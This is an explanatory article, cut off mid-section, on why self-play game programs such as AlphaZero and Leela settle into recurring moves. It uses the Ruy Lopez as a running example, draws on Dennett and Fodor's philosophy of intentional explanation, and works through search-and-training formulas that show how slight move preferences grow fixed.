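# Explaining the strategies of game-playing AI through recurring move patterns

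## How a program learns to prefer certain moves

Game-playing AI is the branch of artificial intelligence that builds programs to play games such as chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). For decades, programmers wrote human knowledge of the game into these programs by hand. Since 2017, several of the best-known systems have instead learned by playing against themselves, starting with only the rules. They still settle into regular ways of playing, repeating the same openings and local patterns, many of them long familiar to human players. Observers often call these regularities habits, a word that describes what a program does without explaining why. The explanation depends on how the program learns and how it picks a move.

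### Openings, corner sequences and chess notation

An opening is the first phase of a chess game, and players also use the word for any named sequence of moves that begins one. Go players have worked out similar sequences on a smaller scale, called joseki, which are played in one corner of the board and leave both sides with a fair result. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A player captures a stone by occupying all the points next to it. Most games start in the corners because territory is easiest to secure there. A joseki that suits one game can be a mistake in another, because its worth depends on the stones elsewhere on the board.

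Chess players write their moves in algebraic notation, which FIDE, the international chess federation, sets out in *Appendix C. Algebraic Notation*. Every square has a letter for its column (a to h, from White's left) and a number for its row (1 to 8, from White's side). K stands for king, Q for queen, R for rook, B for bishop and N for knight; pawns have no letter. Players write a move as the piece's letter followed by the square it moves to, so Nf3 means a knight moves to f3, and e4 means a pawn moves to e4. An x marks a capture. Three dots after a move number show that the move is Black's.

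The running example is the position after 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5. Each side has moved the pawn in front of its king two squares forward. White's knight attacks the black pawn on e5, Black's knight defends that pawn, and White's bishop attacks the defending knight. This is the Ruy Lopez, named after a Spanish priest who recommended it in the sixteenth century. White does not yet threaten to win the pawn, because if White captures the knight and then the pawn, Black's queen goes to d4, attacks both the white knight and the pawn on e4, and wins a pawn back. Black is therefore free to choose a reply, and two matter most. With 3...a6, Black attacks the bishop with a pawn, so the bishop must retreat or take the knight. With 3...Nf6, the Berlin defence, Black ignores the bishop and attacks White's pawn on e4.

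The first of these replies is more common in human games. The Berlin defence came back into fashion after Vladimir Kramnik relied on it to win the world championship from Garry Kasparov in 2000. Kramnik was later one of the researchers behind *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), which uses the position to compare separate training runs of a single chess program. In the researchers' view, chess theory gives no strong reason to choose one reply over the other. If a program nearly always plays the same one of two sound moves, the quality of the move cannot fully explain its preference.

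### Policy and value

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by one method, with no human games and no opening book, as Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. Researchers who want to look inside such a program often use Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine that follows the same method.

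AlphaZero is built around a neural network, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The network takes in a position and returns a policy and a value. The policy gives a probability for each legal move. In the Ruy Lopez position Black has thirty legal moves, so the policy contains thirty probabilities that add up to one. Saying that the network prefers 3...a6 means only that its policy gives that move the highest probability. The value estimates the game's result for the side to move, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, with 0 for a draw.

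Human players make estimates of the second kind too. Go players usually stop before playing everything out, once they agree on who controls which parts of the board. In Dwarkesh's *Eric Jang*, an interview with an engineer who rebuilt the Go program AlphaGo on his own, Jang compares this shared judgement to a value function.

The network computes both results in stages, or layers. The AlphaZero network that McGrath and colleagues studied has twenty. Its input is a stack of 8-by-8 grids that record where the pieces stand, where they stood over the last few moves, and details such as the right to castle. Each layer transforms the numbers from the layer before and passes on 256 new ones, called activations, for every square, or 16,384 in all. After the last layer the computation splits into two short branches, one for the policy and one for the value.

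The network's parameters stay fixed once training is over, but its activations change with each position. Programmers do not assign a meaning to any single activation, so researchers need experiments to find out whether the network represents, for example, an exposed king.

Leela's newer networks use a different design, the transformer, which is also the basis of language models. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examines one of these networks, BT4, which has fifteen layers and keeps 1,024 numbers for each square. Because each set of numbers belongs to one square, a researcher can study what the network computes about f6 separately from what it computes about a6.

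### Search

AlphaZero explores possible continuations before choosing a move, rather than simply playing the one with the highest policy. This procedure is called Monte Carlo tree search, and during training each search consists of 800 simulations. A simulation starts from the position on the board and follows a line of play, choosing moves for both sides. At every step it favours moves that have a high policy, have done well in earlier simulations and have had few visits so far, and a short formula balances these three factors. When the line reaches a position that is new to the search, the network evaluates it. The program then uses this value to update the average result of every move on the line, and the next simulation uses the new averages.

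Search can overrule the policy. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) gives the example of a network that at first favours a move that wins a pawn. When some simulations run into a dangerous reply, the move's average value falls, and later simulations switch to a safer move.

When the simulations are over, the program counts how many went through each move. Each move's share of the total gives a second set of move probabilities. These are usually better than the policy's, since they draw on hundreds of evaluations of positions further ahead. But the search needs the policy to help choose which moves to explore. Silver and colleagues' AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, against 70 million for Stockfish, a conventional engine of the time, so it had to be selective and relied heavily on the policy to choose positions.

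### One position in one round of self-play

Suppose that, in the Ruy Lopez with Black to move, a half-trained network gives 40% to 3...a6, 30% to 3...Nf6 and 30% to the other twenty-eight moves combined (the figures are illustrative). Its value for the position is −0.1, a slight disadvantage for Black. The program adds random noise to the probabilities, so that the search sometimes tries moves to which the policy gives low probability, and runs its 800 simulations. The lines that begin with 3...Nf6 turn out somewhat better for Black than first estimated. By the end, 400 simulations (50%) have gone through 3...Nf6, 300 (37.5%) through 3...a6 and 100 (12.5%) through the other moves.

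Early in a game, the program picks its move at random in these proportions to keep the games varied, so 3...a6 still has more than a one-in-three chance of being played. Later in the game, it plays the move with the most visits. Suppose it picks 3...Nf6 here. Because the program plays both sides, it runs a new search for White's next move, then another for Black's, and continues until the game ends, in this case in a draw.

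The program now stores the position with two labels: the percentages from the search and the result of the game, which is 0 for a draw. Training changes the parameters slightly, so that the policy in this position moves from 40% and 30% towards 37.5% and 50%, and the value moves from −0.1 towards 0. The policy's target is the whole spread of visits, so it would have been the same if the program had randomly selected 3...a6. The rest of the game, and therefore the value's target, might have been different.

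A single position has little effect on what the program learns. In McGrath and colleagues' runs, each training step used 4,096 positions sampled from the latest million, and all of them adjusted the same parameters. The policy in the Ruy Lopez can therefore change because of games in which the Ruy Lopez never occurred, which is one reason the origin of a preference is hard to trace.

The updated network then guides the next games. When the Ruy Lopez comes up again, the search starts from a policy that gives 3...Nf6 a slightly higher probability, and the search's visit counts become the next training target. Silver and colleagues' chess program played 44 million games this way in nine hours, on several thousand specialised chips.

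### Checkpoints and seeds

McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero for a million steps. After every 1,000 steps, they switched the self-play games to the newest network and saved a copy of it, called a checkpoint. To trace how a preference develops, a researcher can present the Ruy Lopez position to each checkpoint in turn and record how the probability of 3...Nf6 rises or falls during training.

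Training involves randomness in the initial parameters, the search, the program's early moves and the sample of positions used at each training step. A number called the seed fixes these random choices. Comparing two runs that have the same rules, network design and settings but different seeds shows how much of a preference chance can account for.

### Three kinds of system

Research on recurring moves draws on systems that choose their moves in different ways, and the same observation can mean different things in each.

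Self-play engines with search, such as AlphaZero and Leela in chess and the open-source KataGo in Go, work as described above. They choose each move using the search's visit counts. If such an engine always answers 3. Bb5 in the same way, a spectator cannot tell from the games alone whether the policy favoured that reply from the start or the search found it each time.

The network can also play without search, choosing the move with the highest policy. This usually makes it much weaker. Chess players measure strength in Elo points, which run from roughly 500 for weak players to about 3,000 for the strongest humans, and a lead of 200 points corresponds to a score of about 76%. Braun's network, which has 6.3 million parameters, reached 1,658 points without search, 2,456 with 100 simulations per move and 3,251 with 100,000, on a scale that he calibrated against Stockfish. Larger networks play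 well even without search. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* puts BT4's policy at grandmaster level, although the five games that the network won in the paper's test were against a single player rated above 2,100, well below a grandmaster.

Even when a network plays without search, its move preferences reflect the search used to train it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) explains that Leela's training fits the policy to the search's visit counts, so the policy is a fast approximation of what a search would choose. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) points out that this prepares the network poorly for playing alone, because it has learned to predict a search rather than to win without one, and has trained on positions from searched games rather than those its own play leads to. The paper's remedy is further self-play without search. Studies of a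 network's internal workings mostly leave out the search as well. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), for instance, examines Leela's policy network by itself, in a version whose only input is the current board.

The last group of networks learned to imitate people by training on human games to predict the move the player made. The Maia series does this for chess. *Playing Dumb* (2026) describes Maia-2, which receives the position and the players' ratings, grouped into eleven bands from below 1,100 to 2,000 and above. It aims to reproduce the play of each band, including the mistakes. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that Maia-2's successor, Maia-3, predicts the human move in 57.1% of test positions. *Matilda* (2026) mentions a KataGo network that predicts human Go moves for a given playing strength and historical era.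 If a network trained to imitate chess players often plays 3...a6, the obvious explanation is that people often play it.

Systems in different groups can share a network design. Monroe and colleagues used one design for both Maia-3 and a new version of Leela, which gained more than 100 Elo points from it. A single program can also combine the approaches. Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, recalls that AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned a policy from about 30 million human moves. Its search then used this policy to suggest moves, while its value estimates came from self-play. Human examples could therefore explain a joseki in AlphaGo's games, but not in those of AlphaGo Zero or AlphaZero, which learned without human games.

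### Four questions about a recurring move

Four questions are worth asking about any move that a system plays repeatedly, and answering one does not answer the others.

- When in training did the move become frequent?
- By what computation does the trained system arrive at the move in a given position?
- What in the training, such as the rules, the data, the objective or chance, caused the system to acquire the preference?
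- What advantage, if any, does the move bring over the alternatives?

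## What calling a recurring move a habit does and does not explain

Long before any chess program taught itself the game, philosophers argued about whether a remark such as "it likes to attack early" gives us any information about the machinery behind a program's moves or only helps us predict the next move. A remark about a program's habits raises the same question because it is based on the same evidence, a record of moves.

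### Three ways to predict a chess computer

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett described three strategies, which he called stances, for predicting a chess computer's next move. From the physical stance, an opponent applies the laws of nature to the machine's circuits and follows the electrical input through to the printed reply. Dennett thought this would work in principle but take a hopeless amount of labour, although the opponent can foresee a breakdown only from this stance. From the design stance, the opponent knows the program and follows its instructions, assuming that every part works. From the intentional stance, the opponent ignores the machinery, treats the computer as having goals (checkmate, winning pieces) and information (the position, the rules), and works out the best move given those goals and that information.

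Dennett thought that by 1971 the best programs had become too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, so an opponent's best hope was the intentional stance. He regarded the choice between stances as practical. One person can take the intentional stance to play against the computer, the design stance to improve it and the physical stance to repair it. An intentional prediction is the same whether or not the opponent thinks the computer really has beliefs. Because the prediction uses no account of how the system works inside, its success cannot confirm or refute one.

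Dennett conceded that the intentional stance gives no clear prediction when the goals and information do not single out one best move. In the Ruy Lopez, for example, 3...a6 and 3...Nf6 are both sound, so an opponent cannot work out which to expect by reasoning about good play. Someone who has seen the program choose 3...Nf6 in ninety of its last hundred games can predict its move much better. A habit description is most useful in positions like this one, and in positions where the program regularly plays something worse than the best move. Like the intentional stance, though, it does not identify the mechanism behind the moves, because every mechanism that would produce those ninety moves fits the record equally well.

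### The queen that came out early

Dennett's *Brainstorms* (1978) gives an example of a regular bad move. A chess programmer criticized a rival's program by telling Dennett, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." Beginners often make this mistake. The queen is so valuable that it usually has to retreat when a pawn or knight attacks it, and the opponent brings a new piece into play with each attack. The programmer's remark was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing the queen around the board. But nothing in the program amounted to an instruction to bring the queen out. Dennett called the tendency an emergent property of the program's computations.

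*On Being Inexplicit* (Chandler, 2000) summarises the philosopher Robert Cummins's 1986 suggestion of how this could happen. Suppose that a program prefers to bring out its less valuable pieces first and also prefers aggressive moves. In the first few moves the less valuable pieces can rarely attack anything, but the queen can, so the preference for aggression tends to bring out the queen despite the other preference. A programmer searching the code would find no rule about queens. To stop the queen coming out early, the programmer would have to give aggression less weight, which would also change how the program handles its other pieces.

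Dennett told the story in a review of a book by Jerry Fodor, who held that to believe something is to have a sentence-like representation of it in the head that plays the right part in one's thinking. The queen example counts against this, because the programmer's remark was true in a useful sense even though the program had no such representation. Dennett uses other cases to make the same point about computation in general. Someone can divide 67 by 12 by long division, or by repeatedly subtracting 12 and counting the subtractions. Both methods give the same answer, so an investigator needs other evidence to tell which one a person used, such as how long the person takes and what mistakes they make.

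In *Psychosemantics*, Fodor (1987) agreed with Dennett that the program really operates on the principle of getting the queen out early, and that no symbol inside it expresses that principle. A system's rules, in Fodor's phrase, can be "complied with but not literally followed". Any machine must have some rules of this kind, because a computer whose principles of operation were all written down inside it would be like a blackboard covered in instructions, with nothing to carry them out.

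Fodor instead distinguished the thoughts that a mental process works on from the rules by which it works on them. The system must explicitly represent the content of any thought that is an episode in the process leading to an action. It need not explicitly represent the rules, and Fodor counted "get the queen out early" among them. On his view, the programmer's remark describes how the program runs without naming an internal state that causes the queen to move. The remark would become a causal claim if someone found an internal state that stood for an early queen move and showed that it affected the program's choice.

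In his 1988 review of *Psychosemantics*, Dennett argued that people's inability to do without talk of beliefs does not show that beliefs are real internal causes, but he was still willing to treat them as real for research. Biologists once treated genes as simple units strung along the DNA, and doing so led them to the mechanisms that later showed where this picture was wrong. A researcher can likewise assume that a program's habit has a single internal cause, look for that cause, and drop the assumption if the pattern turns out to have several.

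Chandler tried to give the programmer's remark more substance. He argued that a system tacitly desires an outcome if it has a feature whose function is to bring that outcome about, but no internal state that represents the desire. On his account, the program wants its queen out because getting the queen out is a function of its behaviour. The example fits this account badly, because in Cummins's version the early queen is a side effect of two preferences, and the programmer who described it was pointing out a fault. Someone who claims that a trained network tacitly wants its queen out would have to show that training favoured early queen moves because of something they achieved, and no collection of finished games can show that.

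### Mistakes, goals and triggers

Taking the intentional stance means assuming that a system acts rationally. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, objected that everyday explanations don't require so strong an assumption. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives a customer two cents too little change, the obvious explanation is that he is not yet good at sums, not that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or that he is a cheat. Stich thought that people judge others by comparison with themselves rather than with an ideal reasoner, so they find familiar mistakes easy to describe and strange ones baffling.

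If Stich is right, observers will tend to notice a program's regularities more when they resemble human play. Most chess players have met beginners who bring the queen out too soon, so the rival programmer already had a phrase for the fault. A network could have an equally strong tendency that matches nothing in human play, and observers might not have a name for it.

In a footnote that Stich quotes, Dennett notes that chess players predict each other's lapses, as in "He'll forget all about your knight after you move the queen". Dennett regarded such predictions as loose generalisations, and expected that anyone who made them rigorous would end up describing the system's design or physics. Stich disagreed, pointing out that psychologists already study reasoning errors systematically in terms of beliefs and inferences. For a recurring move in a chess program, the two positions differ little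 in practice. A generalisation about the move can be accurate and well tested and still leave open what produces it.

Jonathan Bennett (1993) argued in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* that when a mechanical explanation is available, an explanation in terms of goals is worth having only if it brings together cases that the mechanism alone would leave unconnected. He imagined a sea creature that waves its tentacles and draws them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. One trigger and one movement cover everything it does, so there is no reason to say that it wants food. A goal explanation is worth having for an animal that gets food in many different ways, in response to many different sights and smells, because its actions have nothing in common except that each is likely to bring food. A prediction such as "it will go after that rabbit somehow" relies on that common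 feature.

By this standard, a program that always answers the Ruy Lopez with 3...Nf6 is like the sea creature. It plays the same move in the same position, and saying "it wants to play the Berlin" adds nothing to the record of its moves. The main line of the Berlin leads to an exchange of queens on the eighth move. If the program also exchanged queens early in many other openings, through different moves and from positions with little else in common, "it aims to exchange queens" would identify a pattern across games that a list of openings would not show.

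Bennett used the same idea to decide which goal to ascribe. A monkey's alarm call might be meant to make its companions climb trees, or to make them believe that a leopard is near. Only cases where the call would achieve one of these without the other can show which goal the monkey has. In chess, early queen moves often attack f7, a weak square next to Black's king. To find out whether a program aims to get its queen out or to attack f7, a tester needs positions where the queen can come out without attacking f7, and others where a different piece can attack f7.

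### Habits in the psychologist's sense

Psychologists use the word habit more strictly. Following Anthony Dickinson's 1985 work, they call an action habitual if it persists when its outcome is no longer worth having. The standard test is outcome devaluation. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then makes the food unattractive, for example by pairing it with illness. Next, the experimenter gives the rat access to the lever again but withholds the food, so that the rat cannot learn anything new from it during the test. If the rat presses less, its behaviour depended on what the lever brings and how much that is currently worth. If it presses as before, the behaviour is habitual.

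Klossek, Yu and Dickinson (2011), in *Choice and goal-directed behavior in preschool children*, describe a 1982 study in which Adams compared rats that had made 100 rewarded lever presses with rats that had made 500. Once the food had lost its value, only the rats with less training pressed less. How the training is arranged also matters. Klossek and colleagues taught children aged three and four to perform two actions, each of which played clips from a different cartoon, and then showed them one of the cartoons until it lost its appeal. Children who had learned both actions side by side then preferred the one linked to the other cartoon, but children who had learned each action separately showed no such preference, although they had performed the actions just as often.

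Dickinson argues that someone who constantly repeats one action no longer experiences what happens without it, and so loses track of what it achieves. Self-play programs have a related problem called policy confounding, in which a program's own move choices shape the positions it learns from.

### Devaluing an outcome on the board

To run the same test on a chess program, an experimenter has to change the value of an outcome. Suppose a program plays the Berlin Defence (3...Nf6) against the Ruy Lopez and usually draws. The experimenter then counts a draw as a loss for Black. A human player who chose the Berlin for its safety would switch to something riskier in the next game. The program's response depends on which of its parts the experimenter leaves free to change.

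If the network plays without search and its parameters stay fixed, it will play 3...Nf6 as before. Its input describes the board but not how the game will be scored, so the same position produces the same probabilities. Every other move it has learned would pass the test for a habit in the same way. The result follows from the set-up, so it is not evidence of how the network computes this move in particular.

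If the program uses search, the experimenter can keep the network fixed and set the search to score finished draws as −1 for Black. Near the end of a game, where the search often reaches the final position, the program's play may change at once. On move three, the search almost never gets that far and has to rely on the network's value estimates, which were trained on the old scoring. The experimenter cannot simply convert these estimates, because a value of 0 may stand for a certain draw, now worth −1, or for equal chances of winning and losing, still worth 0. The same program could therefore seem habitual in the opening and flexible in the endgame.

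Retraining the network under the new scoring would probably make 3...Nf6 rarer, but that would be a different test. As Shea and colleagues (2008) explain, even habitual behaviour adjusts after an animal has repeatedly failed to get its reward, whereas goal-directed behaviour responds immediately. A change that appears after thousands of new games shows that the program can learn another preference, not that it originally chose 3...Nf6 to get a draw.

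A more informative experiment on a fixed network changes part of the network's input, such as the position of a piece, so that the usual move no longer brings its usual benefit. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett imagined a mouse that has learned to take exactly four steps and press a bar with its nose. If training had only linked a signal to a set of bodily movements, the mouse would still take four steps and jab at the air after someone moved the bar an inch further away. Everyone expects it to take a fifth step. This kind of experiment tests whether behaviour adapts to a change in what the action achieves, rather than to a change in what the result is worth, which is what devaluation tests.

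### Three programs that play the same move

Suppose three chess programs each bring the queen out early, playing 2. Qh5 after 1. e4 e5. The queen attacks the pawn on e5, Black defends it with a knight, and soon a black pawn moves to g6 and drives the queen away.

One program has an explicit rule that gives a bonus for moving the queen within the first five moves. Another has no rule about queens but rates positions higher when its pieces have more moves available. Playing 2. Qh5 increases the queen's available moves from four to thirteen and White's total from 29 to 39. No other second move gives a higher total, though 2. Qg4 equals it. The standard 2. Nf3 lowers the total to 27 because the knight blocks the queen and a pawn. The third program is a network trained to predict the moves in a large collection of beginners' games. Because 2. Qh5 was common in those games, the network gives it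 a high probability in similar positions.

An observer cannot tell from the queen moves alone which program played a given set of games. A longer record might help, since the program that values mobility would also move its bishops onto long diagonals early. An observer can distinguish the three programs much faster by making deliberate changes.

| Change | Explicit rule | Preference for mobile pieces | Exposure to beginners' games |
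|---|---|---|---|
| The queen already has open lines from its starting square and gains no moves by leaving it | The queen still comes out | The queen stays at home | The result depends on whether the training games contained similar positions |
| The pieces behind the pawns start the game in a shuffled order | The queen still comes out | The queen comes out where that gains enough moves | The preference becomes unreliable |
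| The programmer stops counting available moves | No change | The queen stays at home more often, and the other pieces move differently too | No change |
| The programmer trains the network again without games that feature early queen moves | No change, as this program learned nothing from games | No change, for the same reason | The queen comes out less often |

Of the three explanations, the rule and the preference for mobility describe computations, while exposure to beginners' games describes a cause in training and does not establish what the network computes. A network that saw thousands of early queen moves might have stored something close to a list of positions, or it might have learned to value mobile pieces, which would explain many of those moves. If it learned to value mobility, it would respond to the first change in the table much as the hand-written mobility program does,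 and to the last much as a trained network does. A researcher who has traced a preference to the training data therefore still has to find out what the network learned from that data.

### Where the explanation becomes circular

Calling a recurring move a habit presupposes that a pattern exists but does not establish when it began. Training checkpoints can show this, but many things change in a network at every stage of training, so the timing alone does not identify which change was responsible. As the three programs show, the description also does not identify the computation that produces the move. It does not explain how training caused the pattern either. Bennett observed that saying what an animal wants implies nothing about how it came to be that way, and the same is true of saying what a program usually plays.

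Calling a recurring move a habit does not show that the move is good. Stich made a similar point about evolution, which favours whatever benefits an animal across its environment as a whole. An animal that falls ill once after eating a food and then avoids every food resembling it will be wrong about most of them, but may still do well. Training that rewards a program for winning can likewise produce a preference that helps in most games and hurts in some, or one that has no benefit itself but accompanies another that does.

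Calling a recurring move a habit summarizes a program's play in a way that lets an opponent make predictions, including some about games that never took place. If a program has brought its queen out against a dozen different replies, it is reasonable to say that it would have done so against a thirteenth. The record does not support similar claims about what the program would do under different rules or after different training, because those conditions did not vary in the recorded games.

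Citing a habit as the cause of a pattern is circular if the pattern is the only evidence for the habit. For example, an observer might say that a program keeps bringing its queen out early because it has a habit of doing so, then cite those same games as evidence of the habit. Dennett discussed a similar complaint by the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, who suspected that explanations in terms of beliefs and desires are too easy to fit to any behaviour. Dennett compared such explanations, as Skinner saw them, to the sleep-inducing power that a doctor in Molière attributes to a sleeping powder.

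Dennett predicted that if a thousand American mathematicians were asked to multiply seven by five, more than nine hundred would answer 35. That prediction is testable and almost certainly correct, but it assumes the mathematicians' competence and so cannot explain that competence. A statement about a program's habits can likewise be reliable without explaining what causes them.

Calling a move a habit can still help explain a single instance of it. In self-play, programs pick their early moves partly at random, so one appearance of 2. Qh5 might be an accident. If the program plays it in nine games out of ten, the move is probably neither an accident nor a special plan for this opponent. That still leaves unexplained why the program plays it so often.

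An explanation of a recurring move is circular unless the researcher can identify the cause by something other than the moves it is supposed to explain. Suppose the network's policy gives 2. Qh5 a probability of 85% before any search, and the program stops playing the move when the researcher makes the search start from equal probabilities for all moves. The high probability from the policy then explains the program's choice. This explanation could have failed, since the search might have settled on 2. Qh5 anyway. Dennett described talk of beliefs and messages inside a system as a loan of intelligence, which a theorist has to repay by describing a mechanism that performs their function. Tracing the move to the policy describes part of that mechanism, but the researcher still has to find out how the network computes the 85% and what in its training produced it.

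## How self-play can turn a slight preference into a fixed one

A network's policy might assign one reply a probability of 85%. That figure comes from training, in which the policy guides the search and the search's visit counts become the policy's next target. This loop could strengthen a slight preference, leave it unchanged or gradually erase it. Which happens depends on two formulas, one for exploring moves and one for learning from the result. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues give both formulas in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the paper that introduced AlphaGo Zero.

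### The two formulas

At each step of a simulation, the program follows the move with the highest score:

score(a) = Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average value the search has found so far for move a, and P(a) is the policy's probability for it. N(a) is the number of earlier simulations that went through move a, and N is the number that went through any move in the position. The constant c sets how much exploration matters. KataGo uses 1.1 (Wu, 2019, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*).

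The term after the plus sign is a bonus for moves that the policy favours, and it shrinks as a move gets more visits. With c = 1 and 100 simulations completed, a move with a policy probability of 40% gets a bonus of 0.4 after 9 visits, but only 0.1 after 39.

After the game, training adjusts the network to reduce this loss:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ s(a) · log p(a) + k · ‖θ‖²

The first term compares the game's result z with the value estimate v, the middle term trains the policy, and the last discourages large parameters. In the middle term, s(a) is move a's share of the search's visits, p(a) is the policy's probability for that move, and the sum runs over all legal moves. This term is smallest when the policy matches the visit shares, so the loss penalises a policy that exaggerates the search's preference. For example, if the visits split 55 to 45 between two moves, the term is 0.688 for a policy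 of 55% and 45%, 0.693 for an even policy and 1.094 for a policy of 90% and 10%.

### Two replies of equal value

In the Ruy Lopez example, suppose that 3...Nf6 and 3...a6 are the only replies considered, that the search always gives them equal values, and that the policy gives them probabilities of 55% and 45%. Because the values are equal, each simulation goes to the reply with the larger P(a) / (1 + N(a)). The first goes to 3...Nf6, which halves its figure from 0.55 to 0.275, so the second goes to 3...a6. This is the D'Hondt method, which many parliaments use to allocate seats in proportion to votes, applied to simulations instead of seats. After 800 simulations, 3...Nf6 has 440 visits and 3...a6 has 360, the same 55% to 45% split as in the policy.

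The policy's new target is the same as its current policy. This would also be true of a policy that gave the two replies 90% and 10%, which would produce 720 visits to one and 80 to the other. The loop doesn't favour either reply or restore the balance between them. Wu notes this property of the formula and reports informal tests suggesting that the policy needs it to converge. Other formulas could disrupt training even when they made the program stronger in matches.

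The balance also depends on a setting called temperature, τ. AlphaGo Zero's search probabilities are proportional to N(a)^(1/τ), where N(a) is the number of visits to move a. For the first 30 moves of a game, τ is 1, which leaves the visit shares unchanged. If τ were 0.5, the program would square the visit counts before using them as a target. A 55% preference for one of two equally good replies would then grow to 60%, 69%, 83% and 96% over four rounds of search and training.

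### A small difference in value

To see what happens when one reply is slightly better, it helps to have a formula for the visit shares. Whenever a move has the highest score, it gets the next visit, and the visit lowers its bonus. By the end of a long search the scores of all the moves are therefore nearly equal. Frankston and Howard (2026), in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, show that setting them exactly equal gives

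share(a) = λ · P(a) / (u − Q(a)), where λ = c / √N

and u is the common score, which takes whatever value makes the shares add up to one. Grill and colleagues (2020) had derived an almost identical formula in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* and proved that AlphaZero's visit counts track it. They interpret the search as a compromise between choosing moves of high value and staying close to the policy, with λ as the weight on staying close. More simulations make λ smaller, so the values count for more.

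With c = 1 and 800 simulations, λ is about 0.035. Suppose 3...Nf6 is worth 0.01 more than 3...a6 on the scale from −1 to +1, which is equivalent to one game in 200 ending in a win instead of a loss. Starting from an even policy, the search gives 3...Nf6 56.9% of the visits. If training then makes the policy match the visits exactly, the next search gives it 63.5%, the one after that 69.5%, and the ninth 91.5%. The share grows even though the difference in value stays at 0.01, because each search applies that difference to a policy that already reflects the earlier searches.

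A single search amplifies a slight preference much less than repeated self-play training does. Frankston and Howard illustrate this with two slot machines that pay +1 or −1, where one pays +1 with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4. Starting from an even policy, the search never stops visiting the worse machine. That machine's share of the visits falls only with the square root of the number of simulations, so halving it takes four times as many simulations. A strong preference for one of two nearly equal moves therefore suggests many rounds of training rather than a single search.

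### The pull of exploration noise

Before each search in self-play, AlphaGo Zero combines 75% of the policy for the current position with 25% random noise. The noise covers all legal moves, so each of Black's thirty gets 0.25/30, or 0.83%, on average. A policy of 90% for 3...Nf6 and 10% for 3...a6 becomes 68.3% and 8.3%, and the other 28 moves share the rest. If those 28 are bad enough for the search to drop them at once, and the two replies are equally good, the visits split 89.1% to 10.9%.

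This is a pull towards equality, but a weak one. Each round closes about 2% of the remaining gap, so the policy needs around 32 rounds to fall from 90% to 70%. A small difference in value is enough to resist it:

| Advantage of 3...Nf6 in value | Rounds needed to go from 50% to 90% without noise | Level at which the policy settles with noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It stays at 50% | 50% |
| 0.001 | 79 | 75% |
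| 0.0034 | 24 | 90% |
| 0.01 | 9 | 96% |

Noise also keeps the search examining rare moves. When two replies have equal values, one with a policy probability below about 1 in 800 will normally get no visits in a search of 800 simulations. Its training target is then zero, so training lowers its probability further. Grill and colleagues point out that the search can improve the target only for moves it has visited at least once. Without noise, a program could stop examining a reply and never detect that it had become the better one.

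KataGo handles noise differently. It guarantees some visits to moves promoted by the noise, but then removes most of these extra visits from the training target, because such moves are usually bad. This should weaken the policy's pull towards equal probabilities. KataGo also flattens the policy slightly before each search, using a temperature of 1.03. For two equally good moves, that alone would lower a 90% probability for one of them to 89.4%.

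### What a preference of 90% leaves open

These figures are illustrative and do not come from a real training run. They assume that the policy matches the visit shares exactly after each round, that the noise always takes its average value, and that the two values never change. In a real run, each training step moves the policy only slightly, most of the noise in any one search falls on a few moves, and the same parameters are also used for millions of other positions.

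Even under these assumptions, a policy could have reached a level near 90% in several ways. The reply may have a steady advantage of 0.0034, with noise holding the policy at that level. It may have an advantage of 0.01, and the researcher may be looking at a checkpoint from when the policy was still rising to 96%. Or the two replies may be equally good, and the network may have overestimated one of them for a while. Nine rounds with an error of 0.01 would raise the policy from 50% to about 90%. Once the error was gone, only the noise would bring the policy back down, so the preference could last much longer than the error did.

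The calculation also leaves out the effect of practice. A program that often plays the Berlin trains on many Berlin positions and may learn to play them better, which would give 3...Nf6 a real advantage for that program.

A mathematics problem given to a language model can have several correct solutions, just as a game position can have several sound moves. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026) tracks the logarithm of the ratio between two answers' probabilities. In its equation, a difference in score pushes the ratio away from equality and an entropy term pulls it back. Under GRPO, a common method that samples several answers and reinforces the correct ones, correct answers have equal scores. The ratio between them then has no systematic tendency to rise or fall, but random sampling can make it drift.

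*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) models the update differently and finds a stronger effect: whichever correct answer is ahead tends to pull further ahead. In a small simulation with three correct answers, GRPO started from equal probabilities and collapsed onto an arbitrary one of them. AlphaZero should be less prone to this, because its policy learns from how search visits are spread across all the moves. Chance has to affect it in other ways, such as through the noise or a lucky run of results that distorts the value estimates.

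### Cues that hold only within a routine

A fixed preference changes the games that a program learns from. If it always answers the Ruy Lopez with 3...Nf6, the Berlin Defence, its training games will rarely include positions that follow 3...a6, and it may learn to apply patterns that hold only in Berlin positions to chess in general. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call this effect policy confounding in *Bad Habits*, which studies it in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns from rewards.

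Their theory concerns which parts of a situation an agent can afford to ignore. A representation keeps some of the available information and discards the rest. It is Markov, in the standard term, if what it keeps predicts rewards and later situations as well as the full information would, for every situation and every action. Suau and colleagues define a weaker property. A representation Φ is π-Markov, where π is the agent's own policy, if it predicts equally well for the situations that the agent reaches under that policy and the actions that it takes there. For rewards, the condition is

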